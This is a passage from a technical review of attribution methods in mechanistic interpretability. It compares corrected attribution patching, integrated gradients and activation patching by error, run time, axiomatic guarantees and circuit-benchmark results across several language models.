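The errors were already small before correction. In Gemma-2-9B, uncorrected attribution patching had a total error below 2% of the total effect on all three tasks, so an analyst who can accept a 2% error needs no correction. Both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. Rounding also affects the comparison, since the 17% reduction on IOI fell to 10% when the researchers computed the true effects with a more precise final readout.

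### Timing the methods side by side

The same paper also reports running times for its comparison of HVP and IG corrections, which covered 256 neurons per layer of Gemma-2-9B with 30 prompt groups per task. Guided-AP and activation patching ran on the same hardware. The table gives seconds per layer and the total error on IOI as a share of the total effect.

| Method | IOI error | IOI time | Factual time | Agreement time |
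|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.474% | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Patching the largest estimates | 1.292% | 2.61 | 1.29 | 1.67 |
| Guided-AP | 0.952% | 2.69 | 1.30 | 1.64 |
| One-step HVP, 256 neurons | 1.321% | 18.69 | 18.70 | 18.76 |
| Four-point IG, 256 neurons | 1.313% | 73.76 | 73.31 | 73.33 |
| Five-step HVP, 256 neurons | 1.313% | 169.23 | 169.15 | 169.68 |
| Patching all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 125.24 | 53.43 | 69.23 |

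Correcting 256 neurons with the five-step method took longer than measuring the effects of all 14,336 exactly. Per neuron, even the one-step correction took roughly 8 to 20 times as long as activation patching. On all three tasks, patching the neurons with the largest estimated effects gave a lower error than any of the derivative-based corrections and took a small fraction of the time.

Based on the pass counts, the gap should be smaller, between 2 and 5 times. Batching probably accounts for some of the difference. In a separate measurement on Qwen3-8B, one product took about as long as 15 exact measurements, but the researchers ran the patches in batches of 16 and the products one at a time. Better software could narrow the gap, though activation patching would probably still be faster, given the pass counts.

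In these timings, IG with four sample points matched the accuracy of the five-step HVP correction in less than half the time. The IG runs used Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a rule whose n sample points and weights integrate any polynomial of degree up to 2n − 1 exactly.

Guided-AP had the lowest error of all the approximations on every task, mainly because its shift also improves the thousands of estimates that the other methods leave unchanged. Whether it saves time depends on the accuracy required. On IOI, reaching a 1% error by patching the largest estimates took 2,416 measurements and 16.4 seconds per layer, while Guided-AP reached 0.94% in 2.1 seconds. On subject–verb agreement, patching needed only 32 measurements and 0.4 seconds, so Guided-AP was slower. On factual completion, Guided-AP had an error of 1.20%, above the 1% target.

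### Reusing errors across prompts

A component's error also tends to recur across prompts for the same task. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* describes a version of Guided-AP for estimating each component's average effect over a dataset. It measures errors on calibration prompts and adds each component's mean error to its average estimate, so the prompts under study need no activation patching.

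With 1,600 measurements spread over 50 calibration prompts, this correction reduced the error in attention heads' estimated average effects on factual completion by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B. These are the largest gains in the paper, and they came from measuring only 13% to 18% of the heads. Using the same measurements to estimate the average effects directly gave 6 to 15 times more error, because an estimate's error usually varies less between prompts than the effect itself.

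The correction had no clear benefit on the other tasks, subject–verb agreement and IOI, in either model, and it raised the error by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. This is probably because the method measures a head on the prompts where the head's estimated effect is large, and the estimation errors on those prompts may not be typical. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. If the true average error is 0.10 but is estimated as 0.25 from the measured prompts, the correction leaves an error of −0.15.

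Calibration takes time too. Where the correction helped, the researchers project that it would take about 500 to 2,700 prompts to make up the time spent on calibration. Zhang and Wang's main comparison uses 35 to 280 prompts per task, and for studies of that size it would be better to spend the time patching the largest estimates.

HVPs are also useful during calibration for deciding what to measure. The researchers used products with random signs to estimate every head's curvature on the calibration prompts, then patched the heads likely to have the largest errors. Over a projected 10,000 prompts with 128 measurements each, this reduced the error on factual completion by 31% to 35% compared with patching the largest estimates for the same total time. Choosing heads from exactly measured errors gave no clear improvement on that task. Each random-sign product covers all the heads, whereas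 an exact measurement covers only one.

### Finding interactions by sampling

Measuring every interaction is harder. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, so applying the four-run formula to every pair would take about half a million runs, and triples would take far more.

*ProxySPEX*, by Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, builds on SPEX, a method that Kang and colleagues proposed in 2025. SPEX runs the model with many subsets of the input masked. It can handle about 1,000 features because it assumes that only a few interactions matter, but it still needs tens of thousands of runs.

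ProxySPEX adds the assumption that important interactions are hierarchical: when three features interact, the pairs and single features among them usually matter too. It masks features, records the model's outputs, fits gradient-boosted decision trees to them, and extracts the interactions from the trees. A tree that splits on whether a is present and then on whether b is present can represent 2ab exactly, by outputting 2 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX needs a tenth as many model runs as SPEX and reconstructs the model's outputs 20% more faithfully than methods that score features individually. They also used it to find interactions between attention heads, within and across layers, on a question-answering task.

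The hierarchy assumption has exceptions, such as XOR. Neither of its features has an effect alone when averaged over random masks, so a tree that chooses its splits one at a time gets no improvement from the first split and may never make the second.

HVPs compare better for interactions than for isolated effects, because one product gives the second derivatives for a component paired with every other component. For 1,000 features, 1,000 products take as much computation as 2,000 to 5,000 forward passes. ProxySPEX probably takes a similar amount, if a tenth of tens of thousands of runs means a few thousand. But the products cover only pairs of components near one point, while masking measures the effects of large changes directly. Testing both on a model with known interactions would show whether the two methods identify the same pairs.

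### Plotting error against time

For isolated effects, the most useful evidence would be a plot of error against measured time that includes activation patching. Patching components in order of their estimated effects gives a curve that falls from attribution patching's error to zero. A correction saves time only if its point on the plot lies below that curve. The plot should show separate and joint HVPs as different methods and name the integration rule for IG, and each method should run at the batch size that suits it.

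The Gemma-2-9B timings come close to this for neurons, and there the HVP correction falls above the curve. Attention heads need a separate plot because a model has far fewer of them, so patching them all takes much less time. Zhang and Wang must have already patched every head they studied, including all 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B, since they needed the true effects to calculate their errors. Publishing those run times would show whether the correction was faster.

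## Whether the axioms guarantee a faithful attribution

No single run can measure a component's share of a joint effect, so defenders of joint-path IG scores rely on axioms, properties they think any reasonable attribution should have. Wang and colleagues warn that these axioms, though desirable, may not be enough to make an explanation useful. Completeness, for instance, fixes the sum of the scores, but the individual scores still depend on the baseline and the path.

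### Changing the baseline

The table gives the IG scores for M = a + a² + 2ab at the input a = b = 1 with different baselines.

| Baseline (a, b) | M at the baseline | Score for a | Score for b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (0, −5) | 0 | −2 | 6 | 4 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Completeness holds in every row. M is 0 whenever a is 0, so M has the same output at the first four baselines, and the scores for each have the same sum. For a baseline of (0, c), the scores are 3 + c and 1 − c, so an analyst can get any score for a by choosing c. With c = −5, the score for a is negative, even though raising a from its input value would raise M.

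In the last row, a gets 0 because its value on the input equals its baseline value. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, describe the same problem in images. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets a score of 0, even in a picture of a blackbird. They list several remedies that others have proposed, such as averaging the scores from a black and a white baseline, or from many training images. Averaged scores are still complete, because they add up to M's value on the input minus its average value over the baselines. But the analyst must then choose a distribution of baselines instead of a single one.

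Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, tested how well IG scores computed with two different baselines predicted a network's response to small changes in one feature. Setting every feature to its mean generally gave worse predictions than setting every feature to its minimum, and both were often close to random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues add that nobody can tell in advance which baseline will suit a task without detailed knowledge of the data and the model.

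Part of the difference between the two baselines may come from the test. For one task, they took a high score as evidence that raising the feature would raise the output. This goes wrong when a feature is below its baseline value. For example, if the output is x, with a baseline of 0 and an input of −1, the score is −1, although raising x raises the output. A feature can easily be below a baseline set at its mean, but not one set at its minimum. Dividing each score by the feature's change from its baseline would remove this error.

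### Many paths, one total

Completeness holds for any reasonably smooth path from baseline to input. Take the baseline (0, 0) again, and let a = t and b = t^k as t goes from 0 to 1. The score for b is 2k/(k + 1), which is 1 for the straight line (k = 1) and 1.5 for k = 3, and a gets the rest of the 4. Across all paths on which neither a nor b ever decreases, the score for b can be anything from 0 to 2.

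Paths that turn back can give scores outside this range. Suppose a path first raises b and then a, which gives scores of 4 for a and 0 for b. Before stopping, it makes one lap around the square:

1. Lowering b from 1 to 0 changes M by −2.
2. Lowering a changes M by −2.
3. Raising b changes nothing, because a is 0.
4. Raising a changes M by +4.

The lap adds 2 to a's score and subtracts 2 from b's, so the scores are 6 and −2. They still add up to 4, but b's score is negative even though raising b never lowers M anywhere in the square.

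### The gap in the uniqueness argument

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, linearity and dummy. Linearity means that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores, and dummy means that a component with no influence on the output gets 0. They also claimed that IG's straight line is the only path that gives equal scores to interchangeable components with equal values.

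Lundstrom and colleagues found that the first claim depends on a theorem about sharing costs, which Friedman published in 2004. The theorem assumes that larger demands never lower the total cost and that nobody's share is negative. A network's output can fall as a feature rises, and attribution scores can be negative, so the theorem doesn't apply. Attribution along the path with the extra lap satisfies all four axioms, but the theorem allows only averages over monotone paths, on which no component reverses direction.

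They fix this by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which says that no score may be negative if M never falls as any component moves from its baseline value towards its input value. This rules out the lap. They prove that the methods satisfying completeness, linearity, dummy and the new axiom are exactly the weighted averages of monotone path methods. They left open whether the original axioms alone allow only averages of path methods, monotone or not.

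Even the repaired theorem allows a large family of methods, including IG and Shapley values, which divide a product such as a²b differently.

The symmetry step also has a gap, because symmetry applies only when two components have the same baseline value and the same input value. A method can use the straight line in those cases and bend the path in others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap with affine scale invariance, which requires the scores to stay the same under changes of units such as Fahrenheit to Celsius. This forces the path to have the same shape for every input and baseline. They prove that IG is the only monotone path method that satisfies both this axiom and symmetry. They also give three other sets of axioms that single out IG, but doubt that one attribution method is best for every purpose.

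The straight-line path now has a sound mathematical justification for anyone who accepts the extra axioms, but this doesn't guarantee that the path's scores predict the effect of changing one component.

### Two models with the same score

Bilodeau and colleagues studied that prediction problem as a hypothesis test. A user has the scores for one input and wants to choose between two descriptions of how the output responds when a feature moves by up to δ from its current value, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. The user may apply any rule to the scores, including a randomized one.

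Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. They need only a weak form of linearity: if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- At least part of the baseline distribution lies outside the range of δ around the input.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that follow either description near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

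IG satisfies the first assumption, as does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

Let specificity be the probability that the user's rule correctly accepts the first description, and sensitivity the probability that it correctly accepts the second. Both refer to the worst case among the models that fit the description. The theorem is

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip reaches a total of 1, so no rule based on the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

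Two functions of one feature illustrate the proof. Let the baseline be 0, the input 1 and δ = 0.2.

| | From 0 to 0.8 | From 0.8 to 1.2 | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | IG score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | x | x | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Model B | 1.5x | 2 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Near the input, the output of A rises with x and the output of B falls, but the scores are the same. The general proof has the same structure:

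1. Choose any two behaviours near the input.
2. Extend each one towards the baseline with a straight line whose slope can be anything.
3. For a function of one feature, completeness makes the score equal to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Choose the slopes so that both models get the same score.
4. Let both models ignore all other features, so that the other scores are 0 in both.
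5. The user's rule now receives identical scores for the two models. If it answers "rising" with probability p, it is right about the rising model with probability p and right about the falling one with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1.

The same construction can produce models that behave identically near the input but have very different scores. If model A's output were −9 at the baseline, its score would be 10, although nothing near the input had changed.

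Later papers sometimes misdescribe this theorem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, write that it proves completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but IG satisfies both. (Their own theorem concerns a different problem, the way importance rankings of correlated features change when someone retrains the model.)

### Average cases and trained networks

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often real scores mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues give an average-case result for the functions axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that at x = 1, a complete and linear score differs in sign from the slope more than a quarter of the time if the average of xⁿ over the baseline is between ½ and 1.

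The proof also assumes that x averages 0 over the baseline, which the statement leaves out. For n = 2 and a baseline that is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability, the signs disagree about 31% of the time, as claimed. For a single baseline of 0.8, which also meets the stated condition, they disagree only about 2% of the time, so the result is weaker evidence against IG with a single baseline than it appears.

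Their experiments are more informative. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction. They tried to predict from the attribution scores whether raising the feature would increase the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

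These networks were trained in the ordinary way, so the failure isn't limited to artificial examples. But the tasks concern small changes around the input, while IG averages gradients along a path from a distant baseline to the input, so it is unlikely to be the best tool for them.

### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, where dividing a feature's score by the change in that feature gives the exact slope. Bilodeau and colleagues also leave out the version of SHAP that averages over absent features given the present ones, though they expect a similar result for it. The theorem doesn't cover attribution patching or EAP-IG either, because their scores needn't add up to the change in the output, but this exclusion isn't evidence in their favour.

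The theorem's most important omission for patching is the change from the input to the baseline. Because the theorem requires a baseline outside the range under study, it doesn't rule out predicting the effect of this change. If the input and baseline differ in only one component, completeness gives the effect exactly. In both models A and B, the score is 1, and setting x to 0 lowers the output by 1.

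A similar argument does apply to isolated effects when several components move together. The functions a + a² + 2ab and 3a + b have the same joint-path IG scores, but their isolated effects are 2 and 0 for the first and 3 and 1 for the second. No rule that uses only the IG scores can distinguish the two functions.

### Integrated Hessians and Hessian-vector products

Integrated Hessians (IH) can distinguish these two functions, because the table for 3a + b has zeros off the diagonal and the table for a + a² + 2ab doesn't. But it can't distinguish models A and B. To apply IH to B, we round its corner slightly, just before 0.8, so that its second derivatives exist, and keep its output at the baseline the same. Both models depend on a single feature, so both tables have 1 in that feature's diagonal entry and 0 everywhere else. More generally, the models in the proof are sums of functions of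 single features. Such models have no interactions, so IH reduces to IG, and the theorem still applies when interactions are separated out.

The theorem doesn't apply to the Hessian-vector product (HVP) correction, because the corrected scores don't have to add up to the total change. If M is quadratic, scores from one joint product do add up, but quadratic functions aren't a rich enough class for the theorem to apply. At x = 1, the slope is 1 for A and −1 for B, and both second derivatives are 0. The estimates are therefore exact for any change of up to 0.2.

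Derivatives at the input can't determine the effect of a large patch unless the class of models is restricted, just as IG scores can't determine the slope at the input. For a patch from 1 to 0, the estimates are −1 for A and +1 for B, but the true change is −1 for both. Adding higher derivatives would not help, however many are used. Suppose model C equals x near 1 but rises to 10 at 0. A and C have the same derivatives of every order at x = 1, yet the patch changes A's output by −1 and C's by +9.

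A per-component HVP estimate or IG score predicts the result of one specified intervention, and running the patched model shows whether the prediction is right. For joint-path IG and IH, however, the available check is whether the scores add up, and models A and B both pass it.

### Restricting the models

Limiting only how steep a model can be doesn't help defenders who reply that trained networks aren't arbitrary functions. If slopes can't exceed 1 in size, we can set the outputs of A and B at the baseline to 0.4 and connect them to the same behaviour near the input, and both scores become 0.6.

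Limiting how fast the slope changes does help. Suppose the slope in component i changes by at most L per unit of distance along the path. IG's score divided by δᵢ is the average slope, and the slope at the input can differ from it by at most L‖δ‖/2. If the average's magnitude exceeds this bound, the slope at the input must have the same sign. In the running example, the average slope in a is 3 and the bound is 2, so the slope at the input must be positive, and it is in fact 5. For b, the average slope and the bound are both 1, so the test is inconclusive.

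Gradients need such a limit too. Bilodeau and colleagues state that gradients can always detect whether a model is sensitive to sufficiently small changes, but in the proof, how small the changes must be depends on the model. At x = 1, the function K(x − 1)² has zero gradient, as a constant function does, but a large enough K makes its output change by any amount within any fixed range δ.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if, for someone who already knows the prediction, it narrows the possible models to a less complex set. They measure complexity with Rademacher complexity, which reflects how well the functions in a set can fit random noise. They prove that gradient explanations are uninformative if the model could be any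 differentiable function, but informative if the model's gradients and curvature are both small. SHAP is uninformative for arbitrary decision trees but informative for shallow ones.

They also suggest strengthening the explanation instead of restricting the model, for example by guaranteeing that it holds throughout a region around the input. They analyse raw gradients and SHAP rather than IG, and their negative results for gradients don't automatically extend to IG because it uses gradients from many points.

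This reply is sound in principle, but it requires a bound on curvature established for the actual model. Zhang and Wang estimated a related bound for language models, on how fast the Hessian changes, and their estimates were sometimes too low.

### Stating the baseline and testing the scores

Another reply is that an attribution is meaningful once its baseline is stated. Sarpong and Commey argue this for all additive attributions and propose a ten-item checklist of assumptions that researchers should report. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that which explanation is considered correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers.

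In circuit research, the baseline is often another prompt that differs from the input in one controlled way, which is easier to defend than a black image. Reporting the baseline makes the scores reproducible and specifies the total change they sum to. But the theorem already assumes that the user knows the baseline, so reporting it doesn't allow the user to infer the model's behaviour near the input.

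The strongest defence is to use attributions only to decide what to test, as Nanda recommended for attribution patching, because the theorem concerns users who draw conclusions from the scores alone. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model on changed inputs. For models whose output never changes by more than the input does, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect, with no false alarms and over 90% sensitivity, whether a 5% change in ten features can move the output by more than 1%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, because the test must search all their combinations. Activation patching avoids this search by specifying one change in advance.

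Follow-up tests still miss important components with low scores, and the axioms don't limit how many there could be. Patching a random sample of the low-scoring components would give an estimate of that number.

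## Whether more accurate scores give better circuits

Follow-up patching can show that one component's score was wrong, but a circuit is a claim about many components at once. An analyst could halve the error of every score and still get the same circuit or a worse one.

### The benchmark and its two measures

The main test so far is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025. An attribution method scores every edge in a model, and the benchmark's software uses the scores to build circuits of ten sizes. It runs each circuit with corrupted values on all other edges, as Hanna and colleagues did, and measures how much of the full model's performance remains. Two numbers summarise the results across sizes:

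- **CPR**, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve of recovered performance. Each circuit keeps the edges with the highest signed scores, so edges that work against the behaviour come last. Higher is better.
- **CMD**, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between that curve and 1, the full model's performance. Each circuit keeps the edges with the largest scores, positive or negative. Lower is better.

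Suppose four edges contribute 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and −0.6 to a total of 1, without interacting. If we add edges in order of their exact signed scores, the circuits of one to four edges recover 0.7, 1.2, 1.6 and 1.0, so CPR is about 1.13 if we average over the four sizes. It exceeds 1 because the two- and three-edge circuits leave out the harmful edge and so outperform the full model. Circuits that matched the full model at every size would score only 1.

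When edges are ranked by the absolute size of their exact scores, the circuits recover 0.7, 0.1, 0.6 and 1.0, and CMD is 0.40. A method that wrongly scored the harmful edge close to 0 would rank it last and get a CMD of 0.28. So exact scores don't guarantee the best CMD, even when no edges interact. They do guarantee the best CPR if edges are added from most positive to most negative, because that order gives the highest possible total at every circuit size.

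### Corrected scores on the benchmark

Zhang and Wang ran plain edge attribution patching (EAP), EAP-IG and the HVP correction on the benchmark's public test set, using isolated effects for the corrected scores. They report the six settings where they completed these runs, and none of them uses Llama. Each cell gives CPR, then CMD. MCQA is a multiple-choice task, and ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions.

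| Model and task | EAP | EAP-IG | One-step HVP | Five-step HVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 1.19; 0.0352 | 1.83; 0.0321 | 2.11; 0.0245 | 2.24; 0.0253 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | 0.27; 0.0407 | 1.64; 0.0192 | 1.57; 0.0181 | 1.76; 0.0176 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MCQA | 0.86; 0.0857 | 1.15; 0.0703 | 0.95; 0.0597 | 1.33; 0.0270 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 1.28; 0.0445 | 3.29; 0.0541 | 1.35; 0.0509 | 2.15; 0.0544 |
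| Gemma-2-2B, MCQA | 1.47; 0.0705 | 1.58; 0.0779 | 1.80; 0.0924 | 1.97; 0.0509 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ARC-Easy | 1.43; 0.0368 | 1.60; 0.0433 | 1.76; 0.0238 | 1.94; 0.0168 |

The five-step correction beats EAP-IG on both measures in five of the six settings. This is the best evidence that correcting scores improves circuits. Some of the gains are large, such as the fall in CMD from 0.0703 to 0.0270 on MCQA in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The evidence for the one-step correction is weaker, because it always has a higher CPR than EAP but beats EAP-IG on CPR in only three settings. The table has no error bars, so narrow wins such as 0.0176 against 0.0192 may not be meaningful.

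The exception is IOI in Gemma-2-2B, where EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.29 and the five-step correction reaches only 2.15. The interactions included in EAP-IG's scores may explain its higher CPR. The correction's lower CPR doesn't seem to come from poor estimates of isolated effects, at least for attention heads, since five steps cut attribution patching's error on this task from 16.5% to 6.6%. EAP-IG improves on plain EAP by CPR but not by CMD, on which plain EAP is the best of the four methods.

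### GIM and exact patching

Edin and colleagues ran GIM, which changes the backward pass to estimate joint effects, on 11 combinations of model and task from the same public test set. The table gives their CPR figures for the six settings above and the average over all 11. Activation patching has results for only three.

| Model and task | EAP | EAP-IG | GIM | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
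| GPT-2, IOI | 1.20 | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | 0.26 | 1.63 | 2.02 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MCQA | 0.85 | 1.16 | 2.47 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 1.29 | 3.20 | 3.54 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, MCQA | 1.49 | 1.64 | 2.52 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, ARC-Easy | 1.08 | 1.53 | 2.36 | – |
| Average of 11 | 0.93 | 1.56 | 2.13 | – |

GIM beats EAP-IG on CPR in all 11 settings, despite its larger errors on isolated effects, but the two methods have comparable CMD. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM may be better at distinguishing positive edges from negative ones, which improves CPR but doesn't affect CMD.

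The activation-patching column is a better test of whether accuracy helps. In GPT-2, exact isolated effects give the highest CPR for IOI, in line with Hanna and colleagues' result. But in Qwen2.5-0.5B, exact effects do worse than EAP-IG and GIM on both tasks, and on MCQA they do no better than EAP. Exact scores maximise CPR when effects add up, so this result suggests that edges interact. Differences between the scoring and test prompts could also contribute.

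The two tables come from different experiments, but their scores for EAP and EAP-IG agree to within 5% in every setting except ARC-Easy in Gemma-2-2B, where EAP has a CPR of 1.43 in one table and 1.08 in the other. We can therefore compare the tables cautiously, and the comparison raises doubts about whether greater accuracy explains Zhang and Wang's gains.

As the number of HVP steps grows, the corrected scores should approach the exact isolated effects, so their circuits should resemble those from activation patching. That seems to happen on IOI in GPT-2, where CPR rises from 1.19 to 2.11 with one step and 2.24 with five, close to the 2.30 from exact effects. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, five steps give 1.76 on IOI and 1.33 on MCQA, while exact effects give only 1.21 and 0.85. If both experiments measured the same isolated effects, the corrected scores make better circuits than the quantity they approximate,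 and accuracy can't explain the improvement over exact effects. The experiments may instead differ in some detail, such as which prompt the patches start from. Running activation patching through Zhang and Wang's own code would show which explanation is right.

### Small changes in ranking, larger changes in overlap

Zhang and Wang also compared estimated and true rankings of attention heads. They measured agreement across the whole ranking with Kendall's τ, which is the share of head pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. One-step correction changed τ very little, by between −0.001 and +0.015 on six combinations of model and task.

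They also measure how many of the true top heads a method finds. The table shows the results for the Greater-Than task, with 200 prompts.

| Method | GPT-2, top 5 | GPT-2, top 10 | Pythia-410M, top 5 | Pythia-410M, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 70.1% | 51.7% | 76.0% | 63.4% |
| One-step HVP | 72.5% | 52.4% | 80.4% | 65.0% |
| Five-step HVP | 83.2% | 59.4% | 79.6% | 64.8% |
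| Ten-point IG | 73.0% | 52.4% | 80.0% | 64.4% |
| GIM | 68.2% | 49.7% | 69.7% | 55.9% |

The rise in GPT-2's top-five overlap from 70.1% to 83.2% is compatible with the nearly constant τ, partly because the two results come from different corrections. Zhang and Wang report τ for one step but not for five, and one step raises the overlap only to 72.5%.

The measures also respond to different changes. GPT-2's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs. Swapping the heads ranked fifth and sixth reorders one pair, which moves τ by only 0.0002 but can change the top-five overlap by 20 percentage points. A circuit with a fixed number of heads depends only on which heads rank high enough to be included. A correction can therefore improve the circuit with little effect on the rest of the ranking, or greatly reduce the average error without changing the circuit.

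The τ and top-five figures also combine prompts differently. For τ, Zhang and Wang average each head's scores over prompts before ranking the heads. The top-five figures must be averages over separate rankings, because a single ranking would give an overlap that is a multiple of 20%, not 70.1%. On average, five-step correction finds about 4.2 of a prompt's true top five heads, up from 3.5. An analyst who builds a single circuit from averaged scores may see less benefit.

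On IOI in GPT-2, one-step correction finds all of the true top 20 heads, while attribution patching finds 19. The one it misses is L4H11, which it badly underrates, ranking it 27th. The same head accounts for the gains in the top 15 and top 26. It can't account for the gain in the top ten, from eight heads to nine, because the correction moves it only to 12th place.

All these overlaps are measured against the ranking from activation patching, so they show only that the correction finds heads with large isolated effects, not that it finds a better circuit. GIM, for example, found fewer of the true top five or ten heads than attribution patching in 17 of 18 comparisons across nine tasks, yet its CPR was higher than EAP's everywhere Edin and colleagues tested it.

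Some rows in Zhang and Wang's ranking table may be copies and need checking. The table gives GIM exactly the same values as attribution patching on IOI in Pythia-410M and on factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, but their overlap table shows GIM finding far fewer top heads on both.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

Lower error corresponds even less closely to better circuits for sparse-autoencoder features. Zhang and Wang used pretrained autoencoders with 24,576 features each at layers 5 and 9 of GPT-2 Small. They ran 50 IOI prompts and kept the features with a measurable true effect, about 2,500 per layer.

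| Layer | Mean error, attribution patching | Mean error, HVP | Reduction | Correlation before correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.000048 | 0.000009 | 81.5% | 0.9999 |
| 9 | 0.000669 | 0.000097 | 85.5% | 0.9996 |

After correction, both correlations round to 1.0000. Zhang and Wang conclude that the correction can improve feature-level circuit discovery, but they didn't build circuits from these scores. A correlation of 0.9996 before correction already left less than 0.1% of the variation in the true effects unexplained, so there was little room to improve the order of the largest features. Features with very small effects could still change rank without affecting the correlation much. The correction may also be useful to someone who needs the size of each effect.

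Attribution patching probably does well here because one feature usually makes up a small part of the residual stream, so the patches are small. The result may not hold for features with larger patches, or for autoencoders at other points in the network.

### Circuits that change with the prompt

More accurate scores would also help little if the circuit changes whenever the prompts do. Zhang and Wang cite a 2026 variance analysis of EAP-IG by Maxime Méloux, Maxime Peyrard and François Portet, which found that the method's results are unstable when the prompts or its settings change.

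Li and Subramani measured a related kind of instability. They used EAP-IG and RelP to find a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task, keeping the top 10% of components. They then defined the circuit for the whole task as the components that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They did this for six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five models.

They measured the consistency and specificity of each task circuit. Consistency is the average share of an individual circuit that the task circuit covers. To measure specificity, they set the task circuit's activations to zero and compared the fall in accuracy with the average fall from zeroing the other tasks' circuits. Removing a circuit that is specific to its task should reduce accuracy more than removing another task's circuit.

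| Components and method | Median consistency | Extra damage to its own task |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and feed-forward blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and feed-forward blocks are stable but not very task-specific. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks share 17 components, 14 of them feed-forward blocks, and ablating these shared components damages almost any task. Removing a circuit of neurons mostly harms its own task, although removing the IOI circuit left accuracy unchanged. However, few of the neurons in these circuits recur from one example to the next. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of sparse-autoencoder features behaved much like circuits of neurons and were only slightly more consistent.

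The fixed cut-off explains some of the inconsistency among neurons. The models have 229,376 to 350,208 neurons, so the top 10% contains at least 22,900, and many near the boundary probably have small scores whose order is mostly noise. But Li and Subramani also tried cut-offs from 1% to 30%, and neurons were much less consistent than larger components at every cut-off.

The remaining variation could come from errors in the scores or from the model using different neurons on different prompts. A better correction would reduce only the errors. Measuring the exact effects of a random sample of neurons on many prompts would show how much each source contributes. If the exact effects varied as much as the estimates, the definition of the circuit would need to change. Li and Subramani suggest one option, a "soft" circuit that varies with the input.

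EAP-IG and RelP scores are only weakly correlated, and the two methods' circuits for the same task overlap little. Their circuits of heads and feed-forward blocks have a Jaccard index of 0.23, where the index is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlap much more, with an index of 0.56. For circuits of equal size, these indices correspond to sharing about 37% and 72% of their components.

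On most tasks, ablating either method's circuit does more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and mix of components. Passing this test therefore doesn't show that a method has found the only important set, or even the best one. Adding exact patching to the comparison would be informative, and it is feasible for models with 234 to 1,188 heads and blocks. If circuits from exact scores also overlapped heavily across tasks, better estimates couldn't fix the low specificity.

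### Ranking heads without patching

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, respond to prompt variation by dropping the corrupted prompt altogether. Their method, Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), looks for directions that recur in the gradients of a task's loss with respect to the model's weights:

1. Take 100 examples of a task and write five paraphrases of each.
2. Compute the gradient for every paraphrase and average the five gradients for each example, so that effects of wording partly cancel.
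3. Group the weights by layer and by type, attention or feed-forward. In each group, use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the squared size of the gradients.
4. Score each head or feed-forward weight matrix by its share of those directions, adjusted for its number of weights. Multiply this by a measure of how closely the gradients of different examples agree within the group.

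SCA doesn't estimate an isolated or a joint effect, because its calculation doesn't use a patch δ. The formula for the share, as printed, also gives every retained direction equal weight, so one with 1% of the gradients' squared size counts as much as one with half.

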